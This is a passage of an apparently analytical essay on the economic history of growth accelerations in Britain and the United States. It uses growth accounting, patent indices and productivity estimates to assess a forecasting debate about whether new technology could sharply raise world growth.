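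In Johnston and Williamson's series, output per person grew by an average of 2.04% a year from 1870 to 2000. The next table compares actual output per person with a line that starts at the 1870 figure and grows at that rate every year, so it ends at the 2000 figure.

| Year | Actual output per person, relative to the steady line |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 7% above |
| 1913 | 9% below |
| 1929 | 14% below |
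| 1933 | 44% below |
| 1944 | 21% above |
| 1950 | 7% below |
| 1973 | 2% above |

The Great Depression and the Second World War caused by far the largest departures from the line. Output per person fell 29% between 1929 and 1933, grew more than 9% a year until 1944, then fell 19% by 1947. Yet in 1950 it was fairly close to the line, and closer than in 1929.

Total American output grew almost 10% a year from 1933 to 1944, doubling in a little over seven years. Average growth was therefore above Kokotajlo's threshold for eleven years. The growth came from putting idle factories and workers back to use and from enormous government purchases of weapons, not from a new technology. How much of this counts as output depends on the accounting rules. The economist Simon Kuznets, who led the first official estimates of American national income, thought that government activity was an input to other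 production and did not belong in final output. The Commerce Department disagreed and from 1942 counted government spending in full. Under Kuznets's rule, the wartime peak would be lower.

Smaller departures matter more for the argument from precedent because they lasted longer. Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1900 to 1929, then 2.3% from 1929 to 2000. Comparing just those two periods suggests that the growth rate nearly doubled, but the increase is smaller if the earlier period starts in 1870, because growth averaged 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1929. That average is higher partly because output per person grew 3% a year in the 1870s, after a decade of civil war and slow growth.

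In the 1990s, Charles Jones found that an economist in 1929 could have closely predicted American output per person in the late 1980s by fitting a constant growth rate to past data and extending the line. Over those decades Americans gained far more schooling, did far more research and sold to much larger markets, all of which might have raised growth permanently. Either these changes had no large lasting effect on the growth rate, or other changes happened to cancel them out. Growth figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

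Extending the average growth rate from 1870 to 1913 forward gives a forecast for 1995 that is 20% too low in Johnston and Williamson's series, because growth rose from 1.8% to 2.1% a year. In the Maddison Project's 2020 release, the same method gives a forecast that is 6% too high. Both errors are small compared with what a real growth jump would produce. If growth had doubled in 1913 and stayed at that rate, output in 1995 would have been more than four times the forecast.

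The two datasets nearly agree before 1913 and after 1960, but they disagree badly in between:

| Period | Johnston and Williamson (% a year) | Maddison Project, 2020 release (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1913–1960 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1960–1995 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

On the Maddison Project's figures, American growth per person has averaged about 1.7% a year since 1870, with a slower period before a post-war rise, as in Britain. If those figures are right, "steady 2%" is a poor description. More than half of the disagreement between the Maddison series and Johnston and Williamson's falls in the years from 1929, where Johnston and Williamson's is the official series, which is a good reason to prefer it for those years. The rest comes from 1913–1929 and can't be resolved with official figures.

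### Joining the British and American records

The simplest frontier series uses Britain until 1900 and the United States afterwards. The series should join the two countries' growth rates rather than their levels of output per person, because switching from the British level to the American one would make the gap between them look like a single year of very rapid growth.

The table uses Christiano's British rates and Johnston and Williamson's American ones. In the version that switches from Britain to the United States in 1870, the figure for 1850–1900 combines twenty years of British growth at 1.5% (the Maddison Project's rate) with thirty years of American growth at 2.3%.

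| Period | Britain alone (% a year) | Britain to 1900, then United States | Britain to 1870, then United States | United States alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 1850–1900 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1950–2000 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The next table gives the change from each half-century to the next, first as a ratio and then in percentage points.

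| Change | Britain alone | Switch in 1900 | Switch in 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 to 1850–1900 | 2.5 times, +0.6 | 2.5 times, +0.6 | 4.9 times, +1.6 |
| 1850–1900 to 1900–1950 | 0.8 times, −0.2 | 1.75 times, +0.75 | 0.9 times, −0.2 |
| 1900–1950 to 1950–2000 | 3.0 times, +1.6 | 1.25 times, +0.45 | 1.25 times, +0.45 |
| 1800–1850 to 1950–2000 | 6.0 times, +2.0 | 5.5 times, +1.8 | 5.5 times, +1.8 |

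Joining the records barely changes the overall rise in the growth rate, but it moves the rise earlier. By 1900–1950, only a fifth of the rise, in percentage points, had occurred in the British series, compared with three quarters in the series that switches to American data in 1900. After 1950, growth increases by a quarter in the joined series rather than threefold, which supports Christiano's suspicion that some of Britain's post-war growth was catch-up.

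Joining the records also helps his comparison of 1800 with 1950. The British data alone support that comparison only if one includes growth after 1950. In the joined series, growth had already risen more than fourfold by 1900–1950, so a forecaster can stop there and need not count computers or jet airliners among the technologies the rise required.

The ratios still depend on the early British rate. With Broadberry's 0.7% in place of 0.4%, the growth rate rises only 1.4-fold in the first step and about threefold overall, an increase of 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.8.

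If the joined record switches from Britain to the United States in 1870, growth reaches its modern rate in the second half of the nineteenth century and stays near it. The acceleration would then have been almost complete before most factories had electric motors or most families had a car, which makes the amount of technology behind it look even smaller.

But some of that early leap comes from switching countries. Between 1870 and 1913, British output per person grew 0.8% a year, while American output per person grew 1.8%. The switch in 1870 therefore adds about a percentage point to the growth rate, even if neither country accelerated. The American economy grew 1.75% a year between 1840 and 1860, before the Civil War slowed it. Its acceleration came earlier than 1870 and was more gradual than the joined series implies.

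The right date for the switch depends on how the frontier is defined. In Angus Maddison's original estimates, the United States passed Britain in the early twentieth century, which fits a switch in 1900 or Gordon's choice of 1906. Marianne Ward and John Devereux argued in 2003 that Americans were already ahead in the 1870s, but Broadberry disputed this. The Maddison Project now puts parity at 1880. If Lindert and Williamson are right that the United States had a large lead by 1860, a series that tracks the richest country would have to switch before then.

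A country can be richer without having better techniques, though, just as a farmer with plenty of good land can out-earn a farmer with little land while using the same plough. The Maddison Project still calls Britain the productivity leader of the nineteenth century, so there is a reason to keep using British data in a series meant to track technology, even after American incomes had caught up. Incomes reached parity in 1880, so some American growth in the 1870s was probably catch-up as well as recovery from the war. From 1880 to 1900, with no income gap left to close, American output per person still grew 1.9% a year, more than twice Britain's rate. This is the best evidence that growth near the modern rate was possible at the frontier before 1900, but it covers only twenty years, and growth was slower over the next three decades.

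## How much new technology came with faster growth

Christiano's comparison of 1800 with 1950 requires estimates of how much growth rose and how much technology changed. The change in technology is harder to estimate because it has no unit. Economists have measured inventions by the output they added, the costs they saved, the later inventions that built on them, and the fall in the price of some service. Whether the telephone was a bigger advance than the sewing machine depends on which measure is used.

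Technology also accumulates, so an economy that improves its techniques by 2% a year will be almost unrecognisable after a century, even if its growth rate never changes. Kokotajlo pointed out how different the world looked in 1875, but much of that difference would have built up even at a constant growth rate. Technology raises the growth rate only if improvements arrive faster or people adopt them faster.

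### Growth accounting for a single technology

Growth accounting normally gives one TFP figure for a whole economy. To isolate one technology, economists separate the equipment that embodies it from all other capital, and TFP growth in the industry that supplies it from TFP growth elsewhere. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel did this for American computing, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, did the same for British steam power. The technology's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker is:

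(share of national income earned by its equipment × growth of that equipment per worker) + (its supplying industry's share of output × TFP growth in that industry)

Stationary steam engines contributed 0.14 percentage points a year to growth between 1870 and 1910. Income from the engines was 2.2% of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year, so the extra engines added 0.022 × 3.9, or 0.09 points a year. The engines also became cheaper to run. In 1900 prices, the annual cost of one horsepower to a mill fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million steam horsepower in use near the end of the period gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds the other 0.05 points a year.

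Crafts warns that this is not an estimate of how much slower growth would have been without steam. Mill owners would have put some of the money into waterwheels or other equipment, but steam may also have encouraged investment that would not otherwise have happened. A more important limit for Christiano's argument is that the method measures technology by the growth it adds. One point of technology therefore always yields one point of growth, so the method can't show that technology produced more growth per unit in one century than in another.

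### What steam, electricity, engines and computing added

The table gives contributions in percentage points a year. The steam figures are Crafts's, and his figures for railways draw on earlier work by Gary Hawke and James Foreman-Peck. The middle rows come from *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) and cover what Gordon calls the "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and communications and entertainment. The computing figures are Oliner and Sichel's, as Crafts reports them.

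| Technology | Years | From more equipment | From TFP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Steam engines, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Steam engines and railways, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
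| Great inventions, United States | 1899–1909 | no estimate | 0.27 | – |
| Great inventions, United States | 1909–1919 | no estimate | 0.23 | – |
| Great inventions, United States | 1919–1929 | no estimate | 0.65 | – |
| Great inventions, United States | 1929–1941 | no estimate | 0.84 | – |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
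| Computing and communications, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

Steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution. At its peak, in 1850–1870, it added 0.38 percentage points a year, including 0.26 from railways. Output per hour grew 0.3% a year in 1800–1830 and 2.1% a year in 1856–1873, an increase of 1.8 points. Steam's contribution rose by about 0.36 points, so it accounts for roughly a fifth of the acceleration, although the periods don't match exactly. Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the entire acceleration in output per worker to technological change, including the equipment that embodied it. If both results are right, most of technology's contribution to Britain's first growth jump came from technologies other than steam.

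Gordon never calculated how much the great inventions added to growth, so Bakker and his co-authors did, multiplying each industry's TFP growth by its share of the private economy. Makers of cars and other transport equipment raised their TFP by 7.6% a year in the 1920s, but they produced only 1.9% of output, so they contributed 0.14 percentage points to annual TFP growth. This understates the combustion engine's contribution because it excludes the gains to the farmers, hauliers and shopkeepers who bought the vehicles.

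Electricity raises the same difficulty, since most of its benefits went to factories in other industries. Following the economic historian Paul David, Bakker and colleagues tested whether TFP growth sped up more in the manufacturing industries that added electric motors fastest. It did in the 1920s, by an estimated 0.16 percentage points a year. Electrical machinery and power supply contributed another 0.07 points, bringing electricity's total to 0.23 points, or 14% of all American TFP growth in that decade. They found no such effect in the 1930s. They urge caution about these estimates because economists have no agreed way to measure gains that pass from one industry to another.

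Computing added more to annual growth than steam ever did, even in 1974–1990, before most people had heard of the internet. Part of the gap arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, while Crafts could measure steam only by horsepower. He roughly calculates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.1 percentage points to each of computing's two components. Without it, computing's contribution in 1974–1990 falls to about 0.5 points, still above steam's peak.

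Computing and the great inventions look much closer in size when only TFP is compared. Computing added 0.77 percentage points in its best years, and the great inventions added 0.84 in theirs. Over longer periods, computing added 0.43 points (1974–2012) and the great inventions added 0.49 (1899–1941). Yet output per hour grew only 1.36% a year in 1974–1990, and computing accounted for half of that. A technology can add a good deal to growth without raising the growth rate if it arrives while other sources of growth are fading. One participant in the 2020 exchange similarly said that an economy needs continued technological progress just to keep productivity growth steady.

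### Social savings, patents and prices

A technology's social saving is the extra cost of obtaining the same service without it, usually expressed as a share of GDP. Robert Fogel made the measure famous with his 1964 study of American railroads, in which he compared the cost of moving freight by rail with that of moving it by wagon and canal. He concluded that railroads saved less than 5% of national product in 1890, far less than most historians had assumed. Nick von Tunzelmann applied the measure to British steam engines and also found modest savings.

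A social saving is a one-off gain in the level of output, so its effect on growth depends on how quickly it arrives. A technology that eventually raises output by 20% adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth if it spreads over fifty years, but about 1.8 points if it spreads over ten. Meeting Kokotajlo's threshold, a rise in world growth from 3% to 9% for eight years, would take improvements that raise output by almost 60% in that time.

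Social savings estimates can be too high because they hold the quantity of the service fixed. Without cheap steam, mill owners would have run fewer engines, so applying the old price to every horsepower overstates the loss. The estimates can also be too low if they leave out benefits to users. Tim Leunig later added the time that British railway passengers saved, which considerably raises the estimated benefit by the eve of the First World War.

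A larger problem is that cost comparisons leave out the ways a technology changes the rest of the economy. Crafts thinks these effects were negligible for steam before 1850. Canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow, and inventors had originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. The effects were probably larger after 1850, because steamships cut the cost of trade and the American-designed Corliss engine, which ran more smoothly and used less fuel, helped industry concentrate in cities. Including these effects would increase steam's total contribution and place it even later.

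Patents offer a measure that doesn't depend on output at all. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, analysed the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. For each patent, they calculated:

importance = similarity to patents filed afterwards ÷ similarity to patents filed in the previous five years

A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Rare words count for more than common ones, and rarity is based on the patents granted up to the date of the one being scored. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents used it too, so measuring rarity across the whole collection would have given the phrase little weight and missed Tesla's originality.

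Kelly and his co-authors call a patent a breakthrough if it ranks in the top tenth on their measure, which uses a ten-year window for later patents. Breakthroughs per head of population came in three waves: 1870–1880, 1920–1935 and 1985 onwards. Electricity, the telephone and railways were prominent in the 1870s and 1880s, chemicals and electricity between the wars, and computing, communications and genetics since 1985. A rise of one standard deviation in this count is associated with productivity growth that is 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year higher over the following decade.

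The method gives high scores to most famous inventions. About 250 historically important patents rank, on average, above roughly three quarters of all patents, although pasteurisation and Morse code fall in the bottom fifth. The method may also undervalue inventions that took more than ten years to matter, and overvalue fields such as software where firms began to patent more. Subtracting each year's average score, to remove changes in language, would also hide any rise in importance that all of that year's patents shared equally. The index is therefore better at showing when and in which fields bursts of invention happened than at comparing the total amount of new technology in 1875 and 1995. It also starts too late to cover Watt's engine or the early cotton machines.

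The most direct measure of technological progress is the price of a service that people have always wanted, such as light. Nordhaus's series shows the real price of artificial light falling by about 2.3% a year in the nineteenth century, or roughly tenfold in total, and by 6.3% a year in the twentieth, or several-hundredfold. Progress in lighting therefore sped up nearly threefold. The two centuries can be compared directly because a unit of light was the same in 1800 as in 2000.

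But light is a small part of spending, and it becomes a smaller part as it gets cheaper. If a household spends 1% of its budget on light, a price fall of 6.3% a year saves it only 0.06% of its budget annually. The cost of steam power to a Lancashire mill, by contrast, did not fall between 1800 and 1830, when British growth per person began to rise. Price series also exclude services that nobody could buy in 1800, such as a telephone call or a course of penicillin.

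### From invention to measurable effect

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and steam made its largest contribution to growth 80 to 100 years later. In 1800 Britain got 35,000 horsepower from steam engines and 120,000 from waterwheels. Steam power matched water power only around 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms hardly used any.

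The delay occurred because early steam power was expensive. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower, and his burned 12.5. (Crafts prints "per year", evidently a slip for "per hour".) High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Cornish tin miners, who paid a great deal for coal, were using high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but textile mills didn't find them worthwhile until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. In the United States, steam overtook water power only in the 1860s.

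Railways raised growth much sooner. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and railways added 0.16 percentage points to annual growth in 1830–1850, mostly because the country was building so many of them. By 1855 their capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP.

Electricity had its main effect on American growth in the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor kept the old system of overhead shafts and belts, and gained little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials more easily, and builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories that did not have to support heavy shafts. Owners had good reason to wait until an old building wore out before making these changes. They finally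 did so in the 1920s, when manufacturing TFP grew 4.7% a year after hardly growing in the previous decade.

Computing raised productivity quickly compared with steam and electricity. In the 1980s, economists puzzled over Robert Solow's remark that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared the three technologies and suggested that the real puzzle was why economists had expected a larger effect sooner.

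Kokotajlo suggested that delay might explain why software had not yet raised growth. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help much in predicting when growth would rise, since the delays in these cases range from about 20 to 100 years. Delay also means that counting every invention made by 1950 exaggerates how much technology the earlier rise in growth required. Jet engines, antibiotics and the transistor all existed by then, but most of their effects on output came later.

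### Were the 1930s the most inventive decade?

The delay matters especially for the post-war boom, which helps Christiano's case only if it came largely from technology that already existed in 1950. The economic historian Alexander Field argues something close to this for the United States in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003). He claims that American TFP grew faster from 1929 to 1941 than in any comparable peacetime period of the century, at 2.27% a year. He also claims that engineers and scientists in those years built up a "larder" of techniques that firms had not yet fully used, and that these techniques then fed the growth of the 1950s and 1960s.

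Measured TFP growth in the 1930s depends on the end date. John Kendrick, who produced the standard productivity data, compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower TFP growth than in the 1920s. But unemployment was 14.3% in 1937, against 3.2% in 1929, and idle factories depress measured productivity. Field used 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9%. The country was already preparing for war by then, but Field argues that lessons from war production could not yet have spread through private industry, because only 2.5% of the government's military spending for 1941–1945 had taken place by the end of 1941.

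He also doubts that American industry learned much of lasting use from the war. Output per hour in the munitions industries rose about 25% between 1939 and 1944, but in other industries it fell in 1942 and 1943. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, attributes the progress of the 1930s to the completion of factory electrification, public works such as roads and dams, and research. Employment in research and development rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940 despite the Great Depression, and inventors in the 1930s developed nylon and much of the technology behind television.

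Bakker and colleagues accept that the 1930s were impressive but reject the claim that they set a record. Workers were becoming much better educated, but Kendrick's data missed most of that improvement, so it was counted as TFP growth. After correcting for this, they estimate that TFP grew 1.86% a year in 1929–1941, compared with 1.98% in 1948–1960 and 2.21% in 1960–1973. Field has argued that the 1929–1941 figure should be adjusted upward because the economy had not fully recovered by 1941. Bakker and colleagues reply that the usual unemployment figure counts people on government relief work as unemployed, and that the rate was about 6% without them. Wages and prices were also rising quickly, as one would expect in an economy near full capacity.

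Correcting for schooling seems right in principle, since schooling is not new technology, but the size of the correction is less certain. Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?* (2016) finds the results of one such revision unconvincing, but useful as a check on too much confidence in the 1930s. It also notes that fast TFP growth gives more reason to worry about unmeasured changes in labour quality.

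Christiano's argument requires firms to have had a large stock of usable techniques by mid-century, even if the 1930s didn't set the record for TFP growth. The evidence supports this fairly consistently. Corrected TFP growth was still faster in 1929–1941 than in any of the three preceding decades, and Kelly and colleagues find a wave of breakthrough patents from 1920 to 1935. However, nobody has measured how much post-war growth came from that stock. This is even harder to determine for Britain, because British firms were also catching up with American practice.

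### A few broad technologies or many small ones

Kokotajlo asked which technologies could make the world economy grow 9% a year. Katja Grace, an AI forecaster, questioned whether to expect a short list, since as she understood it, earlier accelerations had not come from a small number of technologies. Christiano agreed that past acceleration came mostly from many improvements that built on one another. On that view, failing to think of a single invention big enough to double growth is weak evidence that growth won't double.

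Kokotajlo replied that the answer depends on how broadly one defines a technology. One could say that the Industrial Revolution came from engines, international trade, mass production, scientific and capitalist institutions, and a few other things. Christiano called this a linguistic trick. He argued that if such a long list is acceptable, one can write an equally good list for the future by naming what people do today, such as manufacturing, logistics, construction, retail and finance, and predicting that all of it will improve. Kokotajlo thought either side could use the trick. He later said that the distinction was a distraction and that he and Christiano had no major disagreement about it.

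Economists have a version of the same dispute. In 1998 Arnold Harberger contrasted growth like yeast, which makes the whole economy rise together, with growth like mushrooms, which appear in unpredictable places. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, an early version of their study, found American TFP growth to be broadly based and consistent with "many diverse sources of innovation". Their later figures, which cover 38 industries, give Grace and Christiano a good deal of support:

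- The largest contributors to TFP growth in 1899–1941 were wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Together they supplied a third of it.
- The industries with the fastest TFP growth were entertainment, electric utilities and transport equipment. Together they supplied about a seventh.
- An industry's TFP growth in one period was a poor guide to its growth in the next, with rank correlations of 0.4, 0.0 and 0.2 between successive periods.
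- The great inventions account for 38% of TFP growth, or only 21% without wholesale and retail trade.

The last figure shows why accounting can't settle the matter. Gordon includes supermarkets among the consequences of the combustion engine, since customers arrive by car and goods by lorry. But people also had to work out self-service, larger stores and better stock control. Whether to credit the gain to engines or to many improvements in shopkeeping is the same question that Kokotajlo and Christiano were arguing about. Farming is also hard to classify, because farmers gained from tractors, pesticides and artificial fertiliser, and making the fertiliser took vast amounts of electricity. When Bakker and colleagues include estimated gains in other manufacturing industries, the great inventions' share rises to 50% for the 1920s and 56% for the 1930s.

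Kokotajlo's view also looks stronger if one asks why growth sped up rather than what caused growth. American TFP growth rose from 0.93% a year in 1899–1909 to 1.63% in the 1920s. The great inventions supplied 0.38 points of this 0.70-point increase, or 54%, and about two thirds excluding wholesale and retail trade. From 1899–1909 to 1929–1941, the increase was 0.93 points, of which the great inventions supplied 61%, but only 31% excluding trade. These shares vary widely because estimates for single decades are noisy. Still, the same few clusters of technology seem to have mattered more for the acceleration than for growth in general.

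Steam accounted for only about a fifth of the acceleration in Britain, which fits Grace's view. However, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), the published version of the American study, describes the great inventions as less dominant than their predecessors in the British Industrial Revolution. Cotton, the most famous of those predecessors, depended on spinning machines before it depended on steam.

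The evidence best fits a combination of the two views. A few broad technologies made many improvements possible, and most of the gain came from the long work of adapting them to particular jobs. Kokotajlo was therefore right to look for a broad technology that might do the same in the future, but he should not have expected the version first sold to look big enough on its own.

### What changed between 1800, 1950 and 2000

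In 1800 a British family lit its home with candles or an oil lamp and carried water in from outside. People travelled on foot, by horse or under sail, and news generally moved no faster than they did. Surgeons operated without anaesthetic, and apart from the new smallpox vaccine doctors had little that worked against infectious disease. Machines spun cotton, but most other work still relied on muscle. Britain's steam engines, waterwheels and windmills together supplied 170,000 horsepower, or about one horsepower for every sixty people. By 1907 there was about one for every four people, not counting internal combustion engines.

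By 1950 a typical American family had electric light, running water, a refrigerator, a radio and a car, most of which would have been unfamiliar to someone from 1800. Doctors could cure many infections with antibiotics. Factories ran on electric motors, farmers drove tractors, and chemists had created plastics and synthetic fibres.

Someone from 1950 would have had much less trouble in a house of 2000. The cooker, plumbing and car would have worked in familiar ways, though the computer would have been new to them. Much had changed outside the house. Jet travel had become ordinary, the contraceptive pill had given women control over when to have children, and biologists could copy and alter genes. The microchip, which Robert Noyce patented in 1961, had spread into most kinds of equipment, and computer networks were changing how offices worked. Poets&Quants' *Kellogg's Papanikolaou breakthrough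 innovations are alive and well* (2019) contrasts Gordon's view that later change was "evolutionary and continuous" with the view of Dimitris Papanikolaou and his co-authors that the present wave is comparable to those of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

Christiano was right that technology had changed less by 1950 than by 2020, but this is almost true by definition, because people in 2020 could still make nearly everything that people could make in 1950, along with much else. Technology still changed a great deal between 1800 and 1950, which brought steam power, railways, electricity, combustion engines, industrial chemistry and modern medicine. If another large rise in growth requires comparable advances, Kokotajlo's "pretty tall order" is a fair description.

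The list could end earlier, since American output per person was already growing at close to its modern rate in 1880–1900, though technology may have contributed less to growth then. Gordon, whose estimates Field reproduces, estimated that American TFP outside farming grew only 0.39% a year in 1870–1891 and 1.14% in 1891–1913. Much of the earlier growth therefore came from adding capital. Bakker and colleagues estimated that TFP growth stayed at or below 1% a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century and rose decisively only in the 1920s, when electricity and engines had spread widely.

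Cumulative TFP growth is a rough measure of how much new technology came with faster growth. Using Crafts's British estimates up to 1899 and American estimates afterwards, TFP at the frontier slightly more than tripled between 1800 and 1941. Over about the same period, growth in output per person rose from 0.4% to 1.75% a year, doubling a little more than twice. On average, each doubling of the growth rate came with a rise in TFP of about 70%, roughly the increase in the United States between 1899 and 1941. American TFP doubled from 1948 to 2000, but output per person grew at most a quarter faster in that half-century than in the previous one.

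## Causes of faster growth other than new technology

Growth can speed up because an input that held back the whole economy starts to matter less, because people save more or leave farming, or because a country begins to copy a richer one. Using TFP to measure new technology assumes instead that growth speeds up because techniques improve faster. If these other causes explain much of the rise in growth, Christiano's comparison of 1800 with 1950 overstates how much of it came from new technology.

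### Estimating productivity from wages and plagues

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 without using GDP. They relied mainly on wages and population, which historians know better than output for these centuries. In the simplest version of their model, people work a fixed amount of land:

output = A × land^α × labour^(1−α)

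Here A is productivity, and α measures how strongly output depends on land. If employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output, and the workforce grows in line with population, then:

log(real wage) = constant + log(A) − α × log(population)

More people on the same land means lower wages, and higher productivity means higher wages for a given population. If we know α, we can therefore use wages and population alone to calculate how productivity changed.

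Wages alone would be a very misleading measure of productivity. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population and real wages rose steeply. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. In the model, this is what happens when productivity doesn't change. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which can't happen on a fixed amount of land unless productivity is growing.

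Cause and effect are hard to separate when estimating α, because higher productivity also lets the population grow. Bouscasse and his co-authors therefore used the Black Death of 1348, which killed people for reasons unrelated to productivity. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They estimated α at 0.70, which means that if a third of the population dies, wages rise by about a third.

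The full model of Bouscasse and colleagues adds capital, further plagues and a population that responds to income. They estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The last two rates are only about 0.2% and 0.5% a year. The 95% ranges are 1% to 4% and 3% to 8% a decade, so the size of the speed-up is quite uncertain. Its timing is also uncertain, because the date of 1600 is an estimate and they fixed the later break at 1810 in advance.

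A start around 1600 counts against the popular explanation that growth began because the Glorious Revolution of 1688 limited the Crown's power and made property secure. In the simple version of the model, productivity grew 4.2% a decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% a decade from 1680 to 1810, so the revolution had little visible effect. The same version gives a 73% chance that growth started before 1680, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

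In *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, the economist James Robinson (2023) asked whether an earlier draft of Bouscasse and colleagues' paper was anachronistic in assuming competitive labour markets. They reply that their results would not change if employers underpaid workers by a constant proportion. If employers gradually lost power over wages, the model would wrongly count the effect as productivity growth, but they expect the error to be small because the process was slow. Robinson also pointed out that the paper describes a change in trend without testing what caused it, which remains a valid criticism.

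### Why growth rose more than productivity

The estimate for the period after 1810 depends heavily on how the model treats land.

| Version of the model | Productivity growth before 1810 (% a decade) | Productivity growth after 1810 (% a decade) |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land allowed to matter less after 1760 | 2 | 5 |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version because rents in England rose only modestly even as population and capital grew. The population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and the capital stock grew even faster. If output had depended on land as much as before, land would have become very scarce and rents would have risen much more, so land must have become less important. They estimate that land's exponent fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, while capital's rose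 from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36.

This change makes output grow faster even if productivity growth doesn't change, because it gives more weight to the inputs that are growing and less to the one that is fixed. Suppose population grows 1.3% a year, as in Broadberry's figures for the early nineteenth century, and capital grows 2.1%, the 1800–1860 average in *Accounting for Breakout in Britain* (Tepper and Borowiecki, 2013). Labour and capital together then add 0.8 percentage points a year to output growth with the old exponents, and 1.2 with those of 1860. The gain of 0.4 points is slightly larger than the 0.3 points a year from productivity growth rising from 2% to 5% a decade.

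It is hard to tell from GDP figures which version is right. Total output would grow about 2.3% a year with the old exponents and productivity growth of 16% a decade, and about 1.7% a year with the 1860 exponents and productivity growth of 5% a decade. Broadberry's measured rate, 2.1%, is between the two.

Crowding on the land also slowed growth per person. Once capital has adjusted, each 1% rise in population lowers output per person by 0.7% with the old exponents and by 0.45% with those of 1860. In the early period, population growth of 1.3% a year therefore lowered Britain's growth per person by between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points. By 1950–2000, when population grew 0.3% a year, the reduction was at most about 0.1 points. On these figures, a substantial part of the rise in British growth per person since 1800 came from slower population growth and less dependence on land for food. The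 effect is smaller if land is given less weight. With the 15% used earlier to compare British and American farmland, the reduction in the early period is only 0.2 points.

The estimates changed a lot between drafts. In June 2021, Bouscasse and colleagues reported productivity growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and 18% afterwards. Their main model then had no capital and kept land's importance fixed, and they concluded that the Industrial Revolution really was revolutionary. Slides from November 2022 gave 3% a decade before 1760 and 4% afterwards, and a draft from March 2023 gave 3% and then 6%. The estimated rise in productivity between 1500 and 1850 fell from 440% in the June 2021 draft to 130% in the March 2023 draft and 95% in the published article.

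The start date stayed at 1600 through all these revisions, but the estimated size of the later acceleration changed considerably. Productivity growth rose 4.5-fold in the 2021 draft, by a third in the 2022 slides and 2.5-fold in the published version. How much faster technology advanced during the Industrial Revolution is therefore very uncertain.

### Coal and the escape from land

The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* explains these results in terms of one scarce input, land. Towns and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800, but a shortage of land limited their growth. Steam power then let people replace land with coal, and growth accelerated. The essay argues that this substitution would have been enough to produce the observed acceleration even if nothing else had become more productive. Some forecasters see replacing labour as the modern counterpart.

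Coal could replace land because, before coal, nearly all energy came from things that grew. Horses ate hay and oats, workers ate bread, and fires burned wood. The historian Tony Wrigley argues in VoxEU's *Industrial revolution energy revolution* that smelting iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have meant covering the whole of Britain with woodland. In his energy figures for England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, coal supplied 1,689 petajoules in 1850, while people, animals, firewood, wind and water together supplied 146.

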